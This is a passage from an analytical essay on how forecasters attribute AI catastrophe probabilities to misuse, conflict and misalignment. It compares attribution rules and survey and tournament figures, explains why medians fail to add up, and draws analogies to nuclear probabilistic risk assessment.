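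An existential catastrophe can happen at most once, and perhaps nobody would be left to classify it. Smaller disasters that killed a tenth of humanity would leave survivors to investigate, but people could hardly allow enough of them for anyone to calculate rates. Forecasters therefore apply attribution rules for AI catastrophes almost entirely to disasters they have imagined. Even if a catastrophe occurred and investigators agreed that a war had started it, they could not tell from that single case whether the right probability for the conflict route had been 2% or 4.5%.

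Errors in forecasts are also less likely to cancel out, because the same person usually imagines the disasters and classifies them. Suppose a forecaster who uses the first-cause rule tends to overlook the origins of wars. For seven of the 35 mixed disasters that conflict started, the forecaster records the next cause instead, which moves four to misuse and three to misalignment. The first-cause figures for misuse, conflict and misalignment then change from 25 / 45 / 30 to 29 / 38 / 33. Imagining another thousand disasters would not correct this, since the forecaster would keep making the same mistake.

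Consistency is easier to test than accuracy. Several forecasters could classify the same written scenarios under the same rule, as the Dutch coders did with death certificates, and rewrite the rule wherever they disagreed. They could also add missing facts to a scenario, which coders cannot do for a real death. If the forecasters agreed only as often as the Dutch coders, they would disagree on 22 of the 100 disasters. Those 22 make up 2.2 percentage points of the 10% total, almost as much as the 2.5 points that the first-cause rule assigns to misuse.

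## Whether route figures can be added up or used to set priorities

Forecasters who agreed on where every chain begins and classified every scenario alike could still disagree about which figures to publish, because they need them for different purposes. Those reporting a total risk need route figures that add up to it, but those choosing between safeguards need to know how many disasters each safeguard would stop. These numbers can add up to much more or much less than the total.

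### The 100 disasters under every rule

The table collects the results from the earlier sections. The last column shows the lowest and highest sums each rule could produce for any 100 disasters, if each disaster involves at least one of the three routes.

| Rule | Misuse | Conflict | Misalignment | Sum | Possible sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cause | 25 | 45 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Last step | 20 | 10 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
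| Priority: misalignment, conflict, misuse | 10 | 20 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Priority: misuse, conflict, misalignment | 45 | 25 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Half to the first cause, rest shared by all | 25 | 27.5 | 47.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Half to the first cause, rest shared by causes outside its chain | 17.5 | 45 | 37.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Weights calculated from the data | 22.7 | 27.2 | 50.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Equal weights, or Shapley shares | 25.8 | 25.8 | 48.3 | 100 | 100 |
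| But-for count | 30 | 45 | 55 | 130 | 0 to 300 |
| Every contributor | 45 | 45 | 70 | 160 | 100 to 300 |
| Single-route disasters only | 10 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 0 to 100 |

The main-cause rule has no row because the example doesn't specify which cause mattered most. Across the rows, misuse and conflict each range from 10 to 45 and misalignment ranges from 30 to 70, and any of the three can be the largest. Misalignment is the largest in most rows, but that doesn't establish that it is the largest route, because several rows are variants of one another and the example gave misalignment 30 disasters of its own.

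The first eight rules always add up to the total because they give each disaster exactly one unit of credit, whole or divided. The sum is at least the total if every contributor is counted, and at most the total if only single-route disasters are counted. The but-for count can be too high or too low because it counts some disasters more than once and misses the overdetermined ones, so even a sum of exactly 100 could contain both kinds of error.

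### Working back from the figures to the total

A reader who has only the contributor figures of 4.5%, 4.5% and 7% can still put limits on the total. It must be at least 7%, because it includes every disaster to which misalignment contributed, and at most 16%, the sum of the three figures, which would be the total if no disaster had more than one route. The single-route figures show only that the total is at least 5%. The but-for figures show that it is at least 5.5%, but they set no useful upper limit because they could leave out any number of overdetermined disasters.

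Treating the three figures as independent risks overstates the chance of a catastrophe, because the routes often contribute to the same disasters. If they were independent, the chance of escaping all of them would be 0.955 × 0.955 × 0.93, or 84.8%, which puts the chance of a catastrophe at 15.2%. The true figure is 10%. Misuse and conflict, for example, both contribute to a disaster in 20 of the 1,000 futures, but if they were independent this would happen in about two.

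The same calculation with the single-route figures of 1%, 1% and 3% gives 4.9%, about half the true total, because those figures leave out every mixed disaster. It is slightly wrong even for the first-cause figures of 2.5%, 4.5% and 3%. Multiplying the chances of escape gives 9.7%, whereas adding the figures gives the correct 10%.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that several credible independent risks raise the probability that developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) will cause a catastrophe. They do, but the size of the increase depends on how often the risks contribute to the same catastrophe. Misuse, misalignment or both contribute to 90 of the 100 disasters. A forecaster who had considered only those two routes would put the total probability at 9%. Including conflict would raise it to 10%, although the probability of a catastrophe that conflict contributes to is 4.5%.

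Combining specialists' estimates is even riskier. Suppose three specialists consider the same 100 disasters. An arms-control scholar classifies each disaster by its first cause and attributes 45 to conflict. An alignment researcher looks at the last step and attributes 70 to misalignment. A police adviser counts the disasters that would not have happened without misuse and reports 30. Each figure is correct under its own rule, but they add up to 145 because some disasters are counted more than once.

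Checking that each specialist's own figures add to 100 doesn't ensure that the three headline numbers do. If all three specialists use a priority rule and put their own route at the top, each specialist's figures add to 100, but the headline numbers add to 160. If they all put their own route at the bottom, the headline numbers add to 50. Other mixtures of rules give sums in between.

### Headlines from the expert survey

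These mistakes are easy to make with the survey by Saeri and colleagues, because it gives each of 24 risks its own probability. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) listed five of them together: dangerous capabilities (21.5%), weapons and cyberattacks (21%), concentration of power (18%), competitive dynamics (16.6%) and false information (12.8%). These figures add up to 89.9%. If the five risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 63%, and including the other 13 risks that experts rated at 10% or more would raise it above 90%.

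The survey supports neither calculation. The first two risks overlap by definition. Saeri and colleagues describe dangerous capabilities as able to cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failures, so that one category includes both misuse and misalignment.

The University of Queensland (2026), where some of the researchers work, gave a much lower figure, reporting that the experts saw at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI over five years. This is true, but the ratings support a higher minimum. If one risk has a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe from any of the 24 must be at least 21.5%. That minimum is a little uncertain because experts rated only the risks they knew about, with between 34 and 163 people answering for each one. The experts who skipped dangerous capabilities might have given it a lower figure.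 Asking the experts for the total probability would have been more informative than any calculation from the separate risks.

### Where an AI-triggered nuclear war would count

Survey organisers can also leave the attribution rule to respondents by asking what AI will "cause". The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, asked 169 people to forecast dangers to humanity and persuade one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records), especially about AI, and that four months of discussion changed few minds. The estimates are now dated, but the wording of the questions still matters.

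Rose Hadshar's summary, written with the tournament's organisers, reports that one question asked for the probability that AI "will cause" human extinction or reduce the population below 5,000. Another set the threshold at a tenth of humanity dying within five years. Some participants clearly counted an AI-triggered nuclear war here. One team argued that armed forces would adopt AI for strategic planning without understanding it, making nuclear war more likely. Another team imagined a military computer virus that passed a simulated attack and then launched a real one.

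The same war would fit the tournament's nuclear questions, which asked about "incidents involving nuclear weapons". The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, chose that phrase to avoid arguments over what counts as a war. It excluded accidental detonations, which it distinguished from deliberate launches in response to a false alarm. It mentioned no exclusion for false alarms from an AI system.

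The median superforecaster put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4% and the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2.13%. Suppose one person held both views, and the same AI-triggered nuclear wars accounted for one percentage point of each figure. That person's chance of at least one catastrophe would be 5.13%, although the two figures add up to 6.13%. If they counted those wars only as nuclear catastrophes, their AI figure would fall by almost half, to 1.13%, though their expectations would not have changed.

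The forecasting site Metaculus uses a narrower phrase in its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), which asks whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be "due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode". The page's address contains "caused by AI", which can mean something different, since a terrorist could cause a catastrophe with an AI-designed pathogen without any AI system failing. Of the 100 disasters, "failure-mode" might cover the 30 that misalignment caused alone or all 70 to which it contributed, whereas "caused by AI" could cover all 100.

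At one point 384 people had answered, with a median of 30% and a displayed range from 10% to 66.6%. Some of that spread may come from different readings of the question. Metaculus shows 25%, with 468 forecasters. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* uses an even broader phrase to describe the series, saying the most likely failure mode is one "related to AI".

Some researchers also classify AI-triggered nuclear war as misuse. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, includes it in an overview of AI misuse, even when automated systems miscalculate and escalation is unintended. PromptRiskDB's *Failures in or misuse of intermediary (non-AGI) AI systems, resulting in catastrophe* reproduces an entry from the MIT AI Risk Repository that files "intentional or unintentional" nuclear escalation under malicious actors and misuse. A forecaster could therefore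 find the same war under nuclear weapons, AI, misuse or conflict.

Differences in wording can't explain all disagreement about AI risk. In a 2023 follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group ended with a median 20% chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. The project's summary uses "AI-caused" and "due to AI" interchangeably, and it includes the question of how better definitions might change the results. But the two medians differ by a factor of more than 160, while changing the rule in the 100 disasters never changes a route's figure by more than a factor of 4.5.

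### Why medians may not add up

When published parts don't add up to the published total, the cause is often double counting or undercounting. But medians can fail to add up even when nobody has made a mistake. Here are three forecasters who use the same rule and agree that the total is 10%.

| Forecaster | Misuse | Conflict | Misalignment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1% | 8% | 10% |
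| B | 1% | 8% | 1% | 10% |
| C | 8% | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| **Median** | **1%** | **1%** | **1%** | **10%** |

The median figures for the routes add up to 3%. In other cases, adding the medians gives a total that is too high. If three forecasters each put 5% on two of three routes and nothing on the third, and each left out a different route, the medians would add up to 15%, though each forecaster's own figures would add up to 10%.

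Averages don't have this problem, provided the same people answer every question. In the table, each route's average is 3.3%, and the three add up to 10%. Medians and averages can differ noticeably in practice, as they did when 368 people had answered the Metaculus question and the median was 35.0% and the average 40.2%. The companion question about "other risks" had only 30 answers, so even averages from the series might not add up.

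The tournament's figures have gaps of this kind. Asked separately about the total risk of catastrophe by 2100, superforecasters gave a median of 9.05%, while their medians for nuclear weapons, AI, biological threats and natural disasters add up to about 8%. For extinction, the total is 1% and the four causes add up to 0.47%. If forecasters had counted AI-triggered nuclear wars twice, the parts would probably exceed the total. But the gap doesn't show that they avoided double counting, because the list of causes was incomplete, the biological figures came from a later survey, and medians don't necessarily add up.

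Another question in the tournament shows how large the effect can be even without overlap. Participants estimated the chance that each country would be the first to use a nuclear weapon against another nuclear power or its ally by 2030. One option was that no country would. The options exclude one another, so there was no attribution problem. The medians add up to between 98.0% and 100.9%, depending on the group, but most of that total is the chance of no such attack. Among the four or five nuclear experts, the median for no such attack was 93.4%, which leaves 6.6% for an attack. The medians for the individual attackers add up to only 4.6%, so nearly a third of the risk is missing.

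### Totals, safeguards and blame

The safest way to publish a total is to ask for it directly, then divide it using a rule that ensures the parts add up to it. A yes-or-no split does this automatically. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* divides AGI-related catastrophes by whether people lose control of the system, and its two figures, 9.1% and 16.9%, add up to its total of 26.0%. The split works like a priority rule with loss of control at the top, so a war that ends in loss of control would count as loss of control rather than with other wars.

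Officials choosing between safeguards need the but-for count and a judgement of how far each route can realistically be reduced. Suppose a government can fund only one of two programmes. Diplomacy would remove conflict from a third of the disasters that involve conflict, and alignment research would remove misalignment from a fifth of the disasters that involve misalignment. By the but-for counts, diplomacy would prevent 15 disasters and alignment research 11. If officials applied the same fractions to the last-step figures, they would expect diplomacy to prevent 3 disasters and alignment research 14, and would fund the wrong programme.

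For small reductions, the sum of the but-for counts is a good guide for planning several programmes together, even though the counts add up to 130. The table assumes that safeguards remove each route from the same share of the disasters that involve it, chosen at random and independently for each route.

| Share of each route removed | Prevented, according to the sum of but-for counts | Actually prevented |
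|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 12.6 |
| 50% | 65 | 56.3 |
| 100% | 130 | 100 |

The sum becomes misleading only when the cuts are deep, since different programmes then prevent the same disasters.

Large cuts in the risk from a single route should also be interpreted with some caution. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that blocking one route is little evidence about overall risk until someone has examined the alternative routes and the weaknesses they share. The 15 overdetermined disasters are an example of this.

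Ranking risks by how much they could be reduced can give a different order from ranking them by size. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, competitive dynamics had a lower chance of catastrophe than weapons and cyberattacks or misalignment, but the experts expected pragmatic measures to reduce it the most, by about ten percentage points, compared with nine and eight for the other two. These differences are small, and the survey described the measures only briefly, so different experts may have imagined different policies. The three reductions also can't be added, because the risks overlap.

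Forecasters don't set priorities by likelihood alone. In the tournament, superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as one from AI, but they still gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of the time of 100 new researchers. They put nuclear risk first only when dividing $50 billion in a world with no existing spending, and only in the final survey. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin. They also thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, which may have influenced their choices.

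Accountability needs a different kind of figure, because only people and organisations can be responsible for a disaster. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the website for the expert survey, divides responsibility into an actor's obligation to deal with a risk, its capability to do so, and its causal influence on the harm. Experts rated these separately from the probability of catastrophe. They held developers of general-purpose AI highly responsible for nearly all 24 risks, and were especially likely to agree on this for malicious use. A government that took a high misuse figure to mean that users were to blame would be making a claim these experts largely rejected.

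The contributor count is the right starting point for the narrower question of whether an actor took part at all. A company that supplied the officer's AI system in the war story couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that the disaster is counted under conflict.

### How nuclear engineers report both kinds of figure

Nuclear engineers publish two clearly labelled sets of figures, only one of which can be added up. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, estimates how often accidents would damage a reactor's core. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose a version for AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They note that in nuclear power the method lets engineers place safety measures at critical points in a sequence of events.

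An assessment starts with a list of initiating events, the disturbances that can set off an accident. Engineers estimate how often each one happens and the chance that the safety systems then fail badly enough to damage the core. Multiplying the two gives the core-damage frequency for that event. The numbers for this plant are invented.

| Initiating event | Times per year | Chance of core damage each time | Core damage per million years |
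|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of outside power | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 6 |
| Major pipe break | 0.001 | 0.002 | 2 |
| Other disturbances | 1 | 0.000002 | 2 |
| **Total** | | | **10** |

These figures can be added up because each accident sequence starts with one initiating event. They are first-cause figures, and engineers fix the list of initiating events in advance to avoid an endless search for earlier causes.

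Engineers decide which equipment to improve by using importance measures, which are calculated for components instead of starting points. The *Fussell–Vesely importance* of a component is the share of the core-damage frequency from sequences that involve its failure. Suppose five of the ten accidents involve failed backup generators, six involve operator errors and four involve failed pumps. The importances are 50%, 60% and 40%, which add up to 150% for the same reason that the sum of attributable fractions can exceed 100%.

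Another measure, *risk reduction worth*, is the plant's present risk divided by its risk if the component never failed. *Risk achievement worth* is the plant's risk if the component always failed, divided by its present risk. A component with low risk reduction worth and high risk achievement worth is already reliable, so improving it would achieve little, but neglecting it would be dangerous.

For the 100 disasters, the count under the first-cause rule corresponds closely to initiating-event figures, the contributor count to Fussell–Vesely importance, and the but-for count to risk reduction worth.

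| Route | Chance of a catastrophe it starts | Chance of one it contributes to | Fall in total risk without it | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 2.5% | 4.5% | 3% | 1.4 |
| Conflict | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 1.8 |
| Misalignment | 3% | 7% | 5.5% | 2.2 |
| **Sum** | **10%** | **16%** | **13%** | |

Only the first column divides up the total. In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 futures include a serious conflict, and 28% of those end in disaster. If serious conflict became certain and nothing else changed, the total risk would rise from 10% to 28%, so conflict also has a risk achievement worth of 2.8. A government might use this number to decide how much effort to put into keeping an existing peace.

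The comparison with reactors is weakest on the quality of the numbers. Engineers can often estimate a pump's reliability from its record. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that modern AI systems don't divide neatly into components with known failure rates, and may fail in new ways that nobody included in the risk model. They therefore recommend broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, over precise probabilities.

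In bands that wide, much of the disagreement between attribution rules disappears. Every route figure in the 100 disasters, from 1% to 7%, falls in the band from 1% to 10%. A forecaster who can't place a risk more precisely than that has little reason to argue over whether misuse deserves 2.5% or 3%. The overlap would still matter when the bands are combined. Wisakanto and colleagues' framework produces a report card with aggregated estimates for all the risks it covers. Adding up two dozen overlapping risks of a few percent each could make catastrophe look nearly certain, which no forecaster expects.
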